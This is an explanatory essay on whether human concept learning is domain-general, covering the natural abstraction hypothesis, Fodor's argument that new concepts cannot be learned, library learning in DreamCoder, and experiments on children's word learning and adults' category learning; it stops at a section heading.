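# Is human cognition domain-general, and can people learn new abstractions on demand?

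## What does it mean to say that people can learn any natural abstraction?

Domain-general learning works in the same way across many subjects, or domains, such as number, faces, language and chess. Domain-specific learning serves one domain and is of little use in others. Psychologists have argued for decades about how much of the human mind belongs to each kind. AI researchers have joined the debate because they want to know whether machines will come to share human concepts, which are mental representations of categories, relations or quantities. Snow is a simple example of the domain-general view. Someone who has never seen snow will have no concept of it, but Lang, Jenner and Chan (2023) write in *Natural Abstractions* that a person who first encounters it later in life needs very few examples to learn the concept.

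They offer no experiment for this. The snow example works because readers already believe it about people, and they are probably right. The bolder claim is that the same holds for everything else, so that people who are shown an unfamiliar regularity in the world and led to attend to it will form the right concept from a few examples or a short explanation. We can call this "learning on demand". Whether people can do it, and how widely, depends a good deal on what makes a concept the "right" one, which a gear illustrates better than snow.

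### What makes an abstraction natural

An abstraction is a summary that discards most detail about a thing and keeps what someone needs to predict or reason about it. For example, a gear turning in a gearbox has an enormous number of atoms, n, each with a speed in three directions, so a full description of their motion takes 3n numbers. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want), pointed out in *Anatomy of a Gear* that one average, the speed of rotation, is almost all the information in those numbers that helps to predict the atoms of another gear further along.

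That average has a second useful property, which is that you can calculate it from any small patch of the gear. Averaging the velocities of the patch's atoms cancels out their random jitter and gives the speed v at which the patch travels round the axle. Dividing v by the patch's distance r from the axle gives the angular velocity, ω = v/r, which is the same for every patch. By contrast, you can't work out the motion of one particular atom by measuring distant patches.

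A natural abstraction is one that many different learning systems would arrive at because the structure of the world favours it. Information that an object carries in many places tends to reach other things, while information in a single spot is mostly lost in noise on the way. Lang, Jenner and Chan give the example of a mouse running from a cat. The movement of each hair on the cat has no effect that the mouse could predict or use, but the cat's position and direction matter a great deal, and they would also matter to creatures with quite different aims.

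### The hypothesis and its parts

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world is full of natural abstractions. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he said that many kinds of mind will converge on a broad class of abstractions, that these are mostly the abstractions humans use, and that they come mostly from information that stays relevant at a distance.

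The phrase "for the most part" allows for mistakes. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, raised the example of the whale, which people once classed as a fish. Wentworth answered that words point to clusters of similar things, and that a whale sits at the edge of the fish cluster and also in the mammal cluster. If you care about body shape, "fish" is still the more useful category. Once biologists could read genomes, ancestry became the more useful way to sort animals for most of their purposes. Wentworth also said that people who used a word for a really unnatural concept would keep confusing each other, because no two of them would have quite the same thing in mind. That is a fair test for words, though a community could presumably also agree on a bad concept.

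Lang, Jenner and Chan separate the claim about minds, which they call the Universality Hypothesis, from the mathematical account of redundant information, which Wentworth has since developed under the name of natural latents. They break the claim about minds into four sub-claims:

1. Most cognitive systems learn subsets of the same abstractions. One may track a gear's angular velocity and another its mass or temperature, but none tracks the jitter of a given atom.
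2. The abstractions that these systems use are roughly discrete. A mind could in principle track some blend of angular velocity and temperature, aω + bT, and by varying a and b one gets an endless range of blends. According to this sub-claim, minds use the plain quantities and leave the blends alone.
3. General-purpose systems can in principle learn all the natural abstractions, including those they have so far had no occasion to learn.
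4. Humans and machine-learning models are both among the systems that use natural abstractions.

Natural abstractions are discrete, which helps people learn them on demand. If every blend of abstractions were possible, a few examples could never show a learner which one the teacher meant.

The sub-claim about general-purpose systems turns the snow example into a thesis about the human mind. It implies that if people have not yet conceived of a natural abstraction, they just have not encountered it yet. Without this sub-claim, people and some other kind of mind might each have some of the natural abstractions, with hardly any overlap, and neither could learn the other's.

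People will learn an unfamiliar natural abstraction "unless it is too complex for our brain". This is a large caveat, since bigger cognitive systems may track things in more detail than human minds can handle. *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024), an essay critical of the hypothesis, gives the example of a tarantula that could sit through lectures on Bulgarian history, and even be elected president of Bulgaria, without forming a good abstraction for Bulgaria. There may be abstractions that are similarly out of reach for people. But without an independent measure of complexity, a defender of the hypothesis can explain any human failure to learn an abstraction by saying that it was too complex.

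Thane Ruthenis, another independent alignment researcher, argues that the exception is small. *Research Agenda* (2025) notes that people understand economies and living bodies even though human working memory is tiny. They do this by chunking, which means breaking a thing into parts, understanding each part, and then understanding the whole in terms of the parts, as biologists do with cells, tissues and organs. Ruthenis infers that the world itself divides into steps that are each simple once you understand the earlier ones. He may be right, but his evidence consists of things people have managed to understand, and we would expect those to divide neatly even if other things don't. Something that didn't divide would look like noise, or like a field that never made progress.

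### How far Wentworth's own wording goes

Wentworth's best-known example of fast learning concerns babies. If you show a baby an apple and say the word, "pretty quickly it's got this apple thing down", he said on AXRP. He pointed out that there are 2^1,000,000 possible pictures a million bits long, and therefore 2^(2^1,000,000) possible ways to sort them into apples and everything else. Each labelled example supplies one bit, which halves the candidates. A learner with no expectations would therefore need about 2^1,000,000 examples, whereas babies need one or two.

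So babies must start with expectations about what sort of thing a word could mean. Natural abstractions would explain those expectations, but so would a bias that human babies share with each other but not with other kinds of mind. Lang, Jenner and Chan concede that similarities between human minds are only weak evidence about minds in general. Learning a word is also different from forming a concept. A baby who has been handling apples for weeks may already have the category and need only the label, so snow is a clearer example, though it has been tested less.

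A reply posted beneath *Abstractions are not Natural* comes closest to an explicit statement of learning on demand. Its writer argues that a fully general agent must be able to use nearly all the natural abstractions in its environment, "possibly picking them up on the fly, sometimes". The writer gives the example of infrared and radio waves, which humans cannot see but which became useful abstractions as human capabilities grew. The words "possibly" and "sometimes" limit the claim, however. Getting to radio waves took instruments and a great deal of physics, and the writer does not commit to the view that attention plus a few examples will usually be enough.

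### Four theses

"People can learn any natural abstraction" covers several claims that are easy to confuse, so each needs its own name.

- *Generality*: the machinery with which people learn works in the same way across domains.
- *Reach*: that machinery can arrive at every natural abstraction.
- *Speed*: once someone attends to the relevant regularity, a few examples or a short explanation will do.
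- *Sharing*: other advanced minds, including advanced AI systems, have the same capacity.

Generality can hold without reach. Fitting a straight line to data is about as general as a procedure gets. It treats rents, rainfall and reaction times identically, and it will never find a cycle in any of them. (Reach can also hold without generality, if a mind has a great many specialised devices that between them happen to cover everything.)

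Honeybees dance to tell other bees where the flowers are, and people's understanding of this dance is an example of reach without speed. Defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis like this case because a human can acquire the bee's abstraction just by hearing it described. *Abstractions are not Natural* replies that only people who care about bees bother, and that even they needed years of study to work the dances out. Both points seem right, but about different theses. That people understand the dance at all is evidence for reach. The years of study are evidence against speed, at least for whoever has to make the discovery; a reader with a good explanation can get the idea in minutes. Speed therefore depends heavily on whether there is a teacher, and the phrase "once attention is directed" can leave out a lot of work by the person doing the directing.

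Some AI researchers worry that people may learn abstractions quickly without AI systems sharing them. Human learning may be fast because people have the right priors (what a learner expects before seeing the data), and a machine might become very capable with different ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, wrote in his reply to Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024) that he would not be surprised to find recognisable thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects more divergence in concepts that concern actions, and the most in concepts whose boundaries depend on the mind that holds them, such as "easy to understand". Humans learn that concept without trouble, but a system that finds nothing difficult might have no such concept, or seven where people have one. Wentworth thinks this kind of failure is less likely than not, and puts perhaps 10–20%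 on Yudkowsky being basically correct about how alien AI systems' concepts will be.

Reach is the hardest of the four to test. Testing it requires a way to identify natural abstractions that doesn't depend on which ones people find learnable, or else the thesis is true by definition. Wentworth's mathematics is an attempt to provide one, but he said on AXRP that his formal framework at the time did not handle mathematical abstractions such as groups and fields at all, though he regards them as clearly natural.

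In *… Wait, our models of semantics should inform fluid mechanics?!?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell (2024) have since proposed a version of reach that is easier to grasp and concerns types of concept. They suggest that human minds already use every basic type that is natural in this world, roughly the types that nouns, verbs, adjectives and short phrases pick out. An eddy in a stream would then be a new instance of a familiar type, an object with a shape and a path. They name two ways this could fail: there might be natural types that are alien to human minds, or people might use types internally that no language can refer to. Wentworth argues against alien types on the grounds that evolution should have equipped people to use whatever types were useful. He also notes that a big change in the environment could make new types natural after human minds had evolved.

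### General process and general competence

A general process works the same way in many domains, while general competence means being good at many of them. A phone has general competence because it can play chess, translate menus and find routes, but it uses a separate program for each, and translating menus doesn't improve its chess. A student might learn Polish and the violin by the same process of practice and correction, and end up bad at both.

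So a chess master who is hopeless at bridge is not evidence against general learning machinery, because the master may have practiced chess and never bridge. Likewise, the versatility of an educated adult is weak evidence for such machinery, because at least three accounts of the mind predict it.

Some researchers think people are general learners who use one set of processes to build a new model for any domain they encounter. For example, *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines* (2025), a perspective article on how to evaluate AI, says that people construct mental models on the spot and quickly adjust them by interacting with a new domain.

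Others think the mind is a set of specialised systems, each with its own subject matter, as in theories of modularity and core knowledge (a small set of early-developing systems for objects, agents, number and space). On this view, many narrow abilities work together to produce what looks like one general ability.

Still others credit culture, meaning language, schooling, and the ideas that earlier generations left behind. They think a person who grew up without these would learn a far narrower range of things, however good their brain.

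## Can a mind learn a concept that it could not already express?

All three accounts assume that people acquire new concepts, and everyday experience seems to support this. For example, most readers will learn a new concept from this description of fierljeppen, a Dutch sport in which players leap onto a pole in a canal, climb it as it tips over, and try to land as far as they can on the other side. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) uses this sport to introduce a famous argument that nobody can learn a new concept, from a description or in any other way.

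The argument comes from Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher who also held that parts of the mind are specialised modules. If he was right, people don't learn natural abstractions on demand, and experience at best activates concepts they have always had.

### Fodor's argument

Fodor went through the original argument in three steps at a symposium in 2005, whose transcript is *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (2005):

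1. To learn a concept is to form hypotheses about what it applies to and test them against experience.
2. Learners have to state each hypothesis in concepts they already have. A primitive concept does not consist of other concepts, so the only way to state the right hypothesis about it is to use that very concept. Nobody can learn a primitive concept, then.
3. Most concepts are primitive.

It follows that people do not learn most of their concepts.

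To illustrate the second step, suppose a child has the concepts CAUSE, GO and UP (philosophers write the names of concepts in capitals). The child can combine them into the hypothesis that lifting something means causing it to go up, and then check this against what people call "lifting". But if RED is primitive, it can't be built from other concepts in this way, and the hypothesis that "red things are the ones that are red" is no use to anyone who doesn't already have the concept.

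Fodor's conclusions changed over the years. In *The Language of Thought* (1975) he focused mainly on expressive power, the range of thoughts that a mind can have. He argued that learning can never increase it, much as no program written in Python can let Python express something it couldn't before. He allowed that a drug or a knock on the head might give someone a new concept, but he didn't count that as learning, because neither is evidence for anything.

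In 1981 Fodor argued that most concepts are primitive. Philosophers and linguists had long tried to define everyday words in simpler terms, and had failed with almost all of them except terms designed to have definitions, such as "prime number". Prototypes, or typical examples, don't help either, because they don't combine properly. For example, combining the typical brown thing with the typical cow doesn't give you the typical brown cow. Fodor concluded that nearly every concept with a word of its own is innate, meaning that experience triggers it but doesn't teach it. This includes CARBURETOR and the concepts of devices that nobody has invented yet.

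The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected that evolution could not have anticipated all this. That is surely true, but it doesn't show which step of the argument is wrong. Laurence and Margolis observed in *Radical Concept Nativism* (2002) that the view had few supporters, but that it was still difficult to say exactly what was wrong with the case for it. Fodor wrote in 1981 that he wasn't convinced, and according to Cowie's *Mad Dog Nativism*, he later retracted the position.

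In *LOT 2* (2008), Fodor replaced this argument with a stronger one. He dropped the premise that most concepts are primitive and argued that people can't learn complex concepts either. To learn the concept GREEN OR TRIANGULAR, you would have to test the hypothesis that it applies to things that are green or triangular. That requires thinking of things as green or triangular, and anyone who can do that already has the concept. He no longer inferred that concepts are innate. He suggested that people learn a stereotype, and that the brain then produces a concept from it by some process that involves no reasoning.

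### One category out of 256

Suppose that objects are large or small, red or blue, and round or square, which makes 2^3 = 8 kinds of object. A category either includes or leaves out each kind, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible categories. A learner who has the feature concepts along with AND, OR and NOT can express all of them from the start, if necessary by listing the members. Now suppose a teacher calls some of the objects "daxes", where a dax is anything small or red, which covers six of the eight kinds.

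A learner with no expectations never generalises here and has to memorise all eight answers. Each label halves the number of candidates, as with the apple pictures, so after seven kinds two candidates are left, and they disagree about the kind that the learner hasn't seen.

A learner who prefers short descriptions does much better. Say the teacher points out three daxes (one small, blue and round; one large, red and square; one large, red and round) and one thing that isn't a dax (large, blue and round). Sixteen categories still fit, but only SMALL OR RED can be expressed with just two feature concepts and one connective. "Small or red but not both" also fits, but its description is longer.

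According to Fodor, this learner has gained only a belief, namely that "dax" applies to things that are small or red. He called this belief fixation, and he was right that the list of 256 hasn't grown. In a Bayesian model of learning, evidence moves probability between hypotheses but never adds a hypothesis. Training a neural network likewise picks out one setting of its weights from a range that the designer fixed beforehand. *fodor on concepts* (2013), a blog post defending Fodor, sums up this part of the argument as "no induction without a hypothesis space" and adds that nobody has ever denied it.

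Still, the learner can now pick out one category from 256, which takes log2(256) = 8 bits of information. Most of the disagreement is about whether this kind of gain counts as learning a concept.

### Learning without circularity

The philosophers Eric Margolis and Stephen Laurence (2011) reply to Fodor's 2008 argument in *Learning Matters*. They think a learner can test a concept before she has it, and they give the example of a student of Scottish country dancing who has missed the class on a dance with eight moves. She watches the others, forms a partial idea of the sequence, corrects it, and watches again. When she realises that she has left out just one move, she has all the evidence she needs, and only then does she put the whole sequence together in her mind.

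They also deny that learning a concept always involves testing hypotheses. A logic student can assemble the concept VALID ARGUMENT on the spot after hearing that a valid argument is one whose conclusion must be true if its premises are true. You probably learned about fierljeppen in the same way. So Fodor's first premise does not hold for learning on demand that relies on an explanation.

These cases concern complex concepts, whose parts the learner already has. For primitive concepts, Laurence and Margolis (2012), in *Abstraction and the Origin of General Ideas*, revive John Locke's idea that people get general concepts by abstracting from particular experiences. In their version, the learner starts with representations of many fine shades of colour and a built-in sense of which shades are similar. Seeing snowballs, paper and milk activates some of these representations. A selection process,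 such as feedback from other speakers, marks off a region of the colour space, and the mind creates a new symbol, WHITE, that any shade in the region will activate. WHITE is a new primitive concept because it doesn't contain the shades as parts, and the learner can acquire it without already needing it to state a hypothesis.

Learning still requires something innate. Even a representation of one exact shade is general, because many objects can share that shade. Laurence and Margolis consider several accounts that start with no general representations, and find that each one either fails to produce the concept WHITE or tacitly assumes it. But having innate representations of shades and an innate sense of similarity is very different from having an innate concept of CARBURETOR.

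Humans are not the only animals capable of this kind of abstraction. Researchers have trained pigeons to tell Monets from Picassos, and Laurence and Margolis think the same process would explain how the pigeons do it. They point out that having the concept PROTON is very different from having the concept WHITE, so abstraction alone can't account for the range of human thought. Rejecting Fodor's view also doesn't commit anyone to domain-general learning. In *The Building Blocks of Thought* (2024), they argue that people do learn new concepts, but also that many concepts are innate or come from specialised learning mechanisms.

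### Is there any expressive power left to gain?

Rule and Piantadosi challenge the picture of the mind behind Fodor's argument. Fodor asked how learning could add to what a mind can express, and they answer that a human mind has nothing left to add. Some systems are universal: given enough time and memory, they can carry out any computation. Even a very simple system can be universal, such as Rule 110, a row of black and white squares that changes according to eight rules. People can learn to operate such systems and reason about them, so Rule and Piantadosi conclude that human minds are universal too. If concepts are computations, a universal mind can already express all of them.

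This concedes much to Fodor. The philosopher Georges Rey takes him to mean that people innately possess every concept they could ever build. The psychologist Susan Carey thinks children use counting words to bootstrap their way to number concepts. She replied that Rey's reading makes possession "unproblematic, but empty".

Carey's complaint also applies to the thesis of reach. If "people can learn any natural abstraction" meant only that some arrangement of their mental parts would express it, the thesis would be true but uninteresting, because a row of squares updated by Rule 110 can express BULGARIA in the same sense. The physicist David Deutsch draws much bolder conclusions from universality, but the mathematical result assumes unlimited time and memory, which people don't have. The thesis is worth testing only if it means that people can find the abstraction with the time and memory they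 have.

Rule and Piantadosi also think Fodor was too quick to call most concepts primitive. They agree that attempts to define everyday concepts in terms of other concepts have mostly failed. But CARBURETOR may consist of simpler computations that aren't concepts themselves, just as a text file consists of bits, which aren't text files. A learner could then test hypotheses made of those parts without having CARBURETOR first. This might explain why a word like "paint" is so hard to define, since we have no names for the parts. The idea is plausible, though they say it is an open question which parts the brain uses. They also admit that it doesn't answer the 2008 argument, which applies to complex concepts as well.

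### Having part of a concept

They answer that argument by saying that a learner can possess a concept to a degree. Let T(c) be the total information, in bits, needed to specify a concept c, and let R(c) be the information that a particular learner still has to extract from the environment to represent it. The learner then possesses c to degree T(c) − R(c).

They illustrate this with imaginary word processors that can all produce the text of *The Hobbit*, which contains about 587,000 bits of information. Each has a full keyboard, so they all have the same expressive power. Some also have unlabelled buttons that insert ready-made passages, and the user has to press these in the right order.

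| What the program offers | Bits the user must supply | Share of the text it possesses |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard only | about 587,000 | about 0% |
| A button for each of 4,850 sentences | about 52,400 | 91% |
| A button for each of 19 chapters | about 57 | over 99.9% |
| One button for the whole book | almost none | almost 100% |

(For the sentence buttons Rule and Piantadosi give 36,316 bits and 94%, but they seem to have used natural logarithms there. The table uses base 2 throughout.)

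The same calculation applies to daxes. A learner who gives a category a probability of p needs −log2(p) bits to identify it. A learner who considers all 256 categories equally likely needs 8 bits, so possession starts at zero. If the learner instead favors short descriptions and gives SMALL OR RED a probability of 1/16, they need only 4 bits, so they had half the concept before the lesson began.

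But probabilities have to add up to one, so a learner whose preferences make some categories faster to learn must learn others more slowly. Averaged over all 256, a learner needs at least 8 bits whatever their preferences are. Rule and Piantadosi call it "anti-possession" when R(c) is larger than T(c), and they suggest that RELATIVITY is a mild case, because people's expectations about space and time make it harder to learn. So if people pick up natural abstractions from a few examples, they must be slow to learn a great many unnatural ones.

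Fodor could say that this just relabels belief fixation as concept learning, and he would be partly right, because on this measure any evidence that makes a hypothesis more probable gives you a bit more of a concept. But for learning on demand, how much R(c) falls and what makes it fall matter far more than the label.

### Building a library

Naming useful combinations of symbols can bring new concepts within a mind's reach. Suppose a mind can combine at most five symbols at once, so it can't express a concept that takes six. If it bundles three of the symbols under one new name and the remaining three under another, the concept takes only two symbols. Rule and Piantadosi argue that learning has then increased what this mind can express. Fodor granted something close to this in 1975, but he thought memory limits were of no theoretical interest and built his argument around minds without such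 limits, which is a strange choice if you want to know what people can learn.

Computer scientists use the same idea in a method called library learning. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that solves problems by writing small programs. It looks for pieces of code that its solutions share and adds a piece to its library if doing so reduces the combined length of the library and the solutions. It also trains a neural network to predict which pieces will be useful for a new problem.

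One of DreamCoder's tasks was to work out, from a handful of examples, a program that sorts a list of numbers. After six rounds of learning on a set of 109 tasks, it found one in under ten minutes. The program uses five function calls and takes the largest number, then the second largest, and so on. To find the nth largest number, it calls a function from DreamCoder's learned library, which was built from other functions the system had learned earlier. Written with only the functions that DreamCoder started with, the same program needs 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for it would take more than 10^72 years.

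The gap is so large because the number of programs to search is roughly the number of options at each step raised to the power of the number of steps. For example, ten functions and 32 steps give 10^32 programs. Adding twenty functions to the library raises the options at each step to thirty, but if five steps are now enough, there are only 30^5, or about 24 million, programs to try. Every addition also widens the search, so naming a combination of functions is only worthwhile if it will come up again. A library would be useful in a world full of natural abstractions, because the same structures would keep recurring.

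DreamCoder could express the sorting program from the start, so Fodor would say that it learned no new concept. But finding the program at that point would have taken 10^72 years, so it was not available in practice.

Its design also makes general and specialised minds harder to tell apart. Ellis and colleagues used the same procedure in eight domains, from list processing to drawing, and it produced a separate body of expertise in each. Someone who saw only the finished libraries might well think eight different systems had produced them. The procedure wasn't perfectly general, though, because they chose a neural network structure to suit the domain, such as one biased towards useful image features for drawing.

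### Do people build libraries?

In *Online library learning in human visual puzzle solving*, Zhao, Sansone and colleagues (2026) asked 30 people to reproduce 14 patterns on a grid by combining lines, squares and triangles with operations such as reflection. Participants could save any shape they made as a "helper" to reuse later. They used helpers in 21% of the steps on the first pattern and 87% on the last, and got 92.4% of the patterns right. A search program without a library ran out of computing budget after the first six patterns, whereas versions that saved each solution solved all 14.

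People took longer on patterns for which the library-building model had to consider more candidates (a correlation of 0.82), but the length of the model's solution did not reliably predict their time. We would expect this if the hard part of learning a concept is finding it among the possible candidates.

Every participant in the experiment had access to helpers, so we don't know how well people would have done without them, and a program with a fixed budget is a poor substitute for a control group. The screen also stored the helpers, so people didn't face the memory limits that are supposed to make libraries necessary. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) cites an earlier study in which library learning only partly explained how people reused abstractions. The researchers had to add other preferences, such as one for economical movements.

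If people do work like this, what they can learn next depends on what they learned before. *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* (2026) predicts that once someone has learned a pattern, new sequences that share it should be easier to discover and remember, while unrelated sequences should stay as hard as they were. The researchers report support for this account from simulations and an online experiment with real melodies.

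Fierljeppen can be explained in one sentence because readers already have the concepts CANAL, POLE and JUMP. Attention can help a learner focus on the right things, but it can't supply missing intermediate steps, and a teacher who tries to supply them all at once soon exceeds what the learner can hold in memory. Someone who knows no algebra is unlikely to understand derivatives from three examples, however closely they attend, but two years later, after learning algebra, the same person may understand them in an afternoon.

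## How quickly do people learn a new concept, and what does attention contribute?

The usual evidence that people learn concepts quickly comes from studies of children learning words. In *Acquiring a Single New Word*, Carey and Bartlett (1978) had nursery-school teachers use an unfamiliar colour word during ordinary classroom activities. While setting up for snacks, for example, a teacher would point out two trays, one of them olive green, and say, "Bring me the chromium one. Not the red one, the chromium one." Nobody told the children that they were learning anything. Carey and Bartlett called the quick first guess at a word's meaning a "fast mapping", and psychologists now use the term for learning a word from one or two exposures.

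The results were weaker than the name suggests. About a week later, a researcher showed nine colours to each of the 19 three-year-olds and asked for the chromium one. Eight chose olive, but so did 6 of 20 children who had never heard the word, a difference that could easily be chance. Those six presumably chose olive because it looked odd next to the other colours. After two more exposures ten weeks later, ten of the 19 chose olive. About half the children had learned something, such as that chromium is a colour, or that olive has its own name, which they couldn't remember. Eight showed no sign of learning, and only one ended up knowing the whole meaning. Another child got everything right after the first exposure, calling olive "crum", but decided ten weeks later that chromium meant green.

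Swingley, a psychologist who studies early word learning, says that fewer than one in ten of the children linked the word to olive green. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) overstate the finding in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*. They write that about half of the children still remembered which colour the word meant some five weeks later, but the original paper says that half had learned something about the word after a week. Other experiments were more encouraging. Heibeck and Markman (1987), in *Word learning in children*, found that even two-year-olds can quickly narrow down the meaning of a new word for a colour, shape or texture, and that they do best with shapes.

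Carey and Bartlett also found that children who knew nine or more colour words learned no more about chromium than children who knew four or fewer. Children who know none seem to have more trouble. Carey and Bartlett describe a dissertation by Rice, who taught colour words to 11 such children of about the same age. The children needed 85 trials on average to learn to say "red" when Rice pointed at red things. When Rice then taught them to tell red from green, four of them still couldn't do it after 1,000 trials over several weeks. These tests were more demanding than the chromium test, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But the children could presumably see red, and they lacked the idea that a word might be about an object's colour, which makes the next colour word much easier to learn.

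### Why three examples are better than one

Suppose someone points to a Dalmatian and calls it a "fep". The word could mean Dalmatians, dogs or animals. If the next two feps are also Dalmatians, all three meanings are still possible, but most people would become more confident that it means Dalmatians, because someone picking dogs at random would be unlikely to pick three Dalmatians in a row.

Xu and Tenenbaum express this intuition as a formula called the size principle. If a teacher picks examples at random from a category with K members, each member has a 1/K chance of being picked, so any particular series of n examples has a probability of (1/K)^n. Say there are 10 Dalmatians among 100 dogs. If "fep" means Dalmatian, the probability of the three examples is (1/10)^3, or one in a thousand. If it means dog, the probability is (1/100)^3, or one in a million. The three examples therefore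 favour the smaller category by 1,000 to 1, while a single example favours it by only 10 to 1.

The learner's prior also matters. Someone who starts by thinking "dog" is 20 times as likely a meaning as "Dalmatian" will still favour "dog" by 2 to 1 after one example, but will favour "Dalmatian" by 50 to 1 after three. These examples carry more information than the labelled apple pictures, which supplied one bit each, because the teacher picks them from inside the category.

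As with the daxes, the learner still needs a restrictive prior. Without one, the size principle would always favour applying "fep" only to the three Dalmatians already seen, because that is the smallest set that fits.

To test whether people reason like this, Xu and Tenenbaum showed 22 students one or three examples of a new word and asked them to pick out other examples from 24 pictures of animals, vegetables and vehicles. They also ran a version with toys for 36 three- and four-year-olds. The table uses dogs as the example, but its figures are the percentage of matching objects that people accepted, averaged over the animals, vegetables and vehicles.

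| Examples of the new word | Adults: other dogs | Adults: other animals | Children: other dogs | Children: other animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Dalmatian | 76% | 9% | 40% | 17% |
| Three Dalmatians | 16% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| Three different dogs | 91% | 4% | 75% | 8% |
| Three different animals | 91% | 87% | 88% | 62% |

The children's version used terriers instead of Dalmatians. When children saw only one toy, the experimenter named it three times, so they heard the word as often as children who saw three toys. The two groups still generalised differently, which suggests that they were responding to the number of examples and not just to how often they heard the word.

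This is good evidence that people need very few examples to choose between categories. But Xu and Tenenbaum mostly used familiar categories, so the children may have needed to learn only the label, like the baby with the apple. The researchers think it unlikely that the children were translating words they already knew, because many four-year-olds don't know the word "animal", and they report similar results with unfamiliar objects. They also tested only which things a word applies to, and learning what makes something an animal may take much longer.

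In *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015), Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum showed people one handwritten character from an unfamiliar alphabet and asked them to find another drawing of it among 20 different characters. People were wrong only 4.5% of the time. A computer program that treated each character as a series of pen strokes was wrong 3.3% of the time. When people and the program each drew new versions of a character, judges could barely tell which drawings were the program's.

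The program had first learned from 30 other alphabets what strokes look like and how writers join them. The human participants had been reading and writing since childhood. So one example was enough to learn a new character, but only for learners who already knew a great deal about characters.

### Some simple concepts take much longer

Kloos and Sloutsky (2008) point out that three-month-olds can tell new cats from dogs after six trials with pictures of cats, yet adults sometimes struggle with categories that a short logical rule defines perfectly. Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins (1961) ran the classic study of such categories. They used eight objects that differed in three two-valued features, like those in the dax example. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight as members of a category, but many are the same problem with the features swapped, which leaves only six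 types.

The original study had only six participants, so Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues (1994) repeated it with 120 students in *Comparing modes of rule-based classification learning*. Each student saw one object at a time, guessed its category, and found out whether the guess was right. They continued until they got 32 in a row correct or completed 400 trials. The error counts below are average error rates multiplied by 400, with no errors counted for students who had already finished.

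| Type | An example of the category | Errors | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Squares | 4 | 44 |
| II | Black squares and white triangles | 13 | 85 |
| III | Black squares and large white shapes | 24 | 122 |
| IV | Anything with at least two of the features square, black and large | 26 | 127 |
| V | Squares, except that the small white square swaps places with the small white triangle | 30 | 134 |
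| VI | Anything with an odd number of the features square, black and large | 57 | over 190 |

The students' shapes had solid or dotted lines instead of being black or white. The order of difficulty matches what Shepard and colleagues found, and the small differences between Types III, IV and V could be due to chance. Students failed to learn the category in only six of 240 attempts. But they made about fourteen times as many errors on Type VI as on Type I, even though they could see all three features the whole time and had nothing else to attend to.

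Type VI can be sorted by a short rule based on whether the number of features an object has is odd. People who think of this rule can sort all eight objects at once, and the rest have to memorise them. The students all knew what an odd number is, but the error counts suggest that few of them thought of using it.

A preference for short descriptions doesn't explain the whole order, either. You can use AND, OR and NOT to state the Type III category in the table at least as briefly as the Type II category, but the students made nearly twice as many errors on Type III. Shepard and colleagues suggested that the difference comes from attention. Only two features matter for Type II, so a learner can ignore the third, whereas all three matter for Types III to V.

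### How attention changes similarity

In selective-attention models, people remember individual examples, or exemplars, and put a new object in the category whose exemplars are most similar to it. According to Nosofsky (1988), attending to some features and not others may change the distances between exemplars in a person's mind, and so how similar they seem.

In a simple version of such a model, each of the three features has an attention weight, and the weights add up to 1. The similarity of two objects is (1/64)^d, where d is the sum of the weights of the features on which they differ. The number 64 is arbitrary, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. If attention is even, each weight is 1/3 and each difference multiplies the similarity by 1/4.

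Now take the large black square in the Type II category, once the learner has seen all eight objects:

- Its own category contains itself (similarity 1), the small black square (1/4), the large white triangle (1/16) and the small white triangle (1/64), for a total of about 1.33.
- The other category contains two objects that differ from it in one feature (1/4 each) and two that differ in two features (1/16 each), for a total of about 0.63.

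The right category therefore has 68% of the total similarity. The same calculation for Type IV gives an average of 75%, so a learner who spreads attention evenly should find Type IV easier than Type II, but people find Type II easier.

But suppose the learner stops attending to size and gives shape and colour a weight of 1/2 each. The small and large black squares now look identical, and each difference in shape or colour multiplies similarity by 1/8. The right category's total rises to about 2.03 and the other category's falls to 0.5, which gives the right category 80% of the combined total. Ignoring a feature doesn't help with Type IV, because all three features are equally useful there. Type II is therefore easier, as it was for the students.

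The learner has to discover which attention weights to use. In ALCOVE, a model that John Kruschke published in 1992, the weights shift gradually in response to errors. Nosofsky and colleagues compared four models with their students' learning curves, and ALCOVE fitted best overall. That doesn't prove that minds work this way, but models without selective attention have trouble reproducing even the order of difficulty.

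### A preference for rules

People also seem especially good with patterns that come from a rule. Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning*, gave people a game in which they had to uncover the red tiles on a 7 × 7 board and as few blue ones as possible. Some boards followed one of eight abstract rules, for example that the red tiles form a rectangle or a tree. Others came from a neural network that had learned to predict each tile of the rule-based boards from the rest. These boards had nearly the same local statistics, such as how often neighbouring tiles match, but didn't follow the rule.

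People did better on the boards that followed rules, while neural networks trained on the game did slightly better on the imitations. The human participants had no training, so they must have already had expectations about likely patterns. Symmetry was an exception, as people did about equally well on symmetrical boards and their imitations. Symmetry is a strong candidate for a natural abstraction, and people see it easily in a butterfly, but Kumar and colleagues suggest that it was harder to recognise in this game because players uncover a board one tile at a time.

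Relying on rules can also mislead people. Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in a review of how people generalise, describe an experiment in which humans and rats were taught two kinds of category. One kind followed a rule about a single feature, and the other required combining two features. Both species learned both kinds equally well. When they then had to sort new objects, the rats did about as well as before, but the humans got much worse at the two-feature kind, apparently because they had been relying on rules that didn't quite fit.

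### What happens when someone tells people where to look

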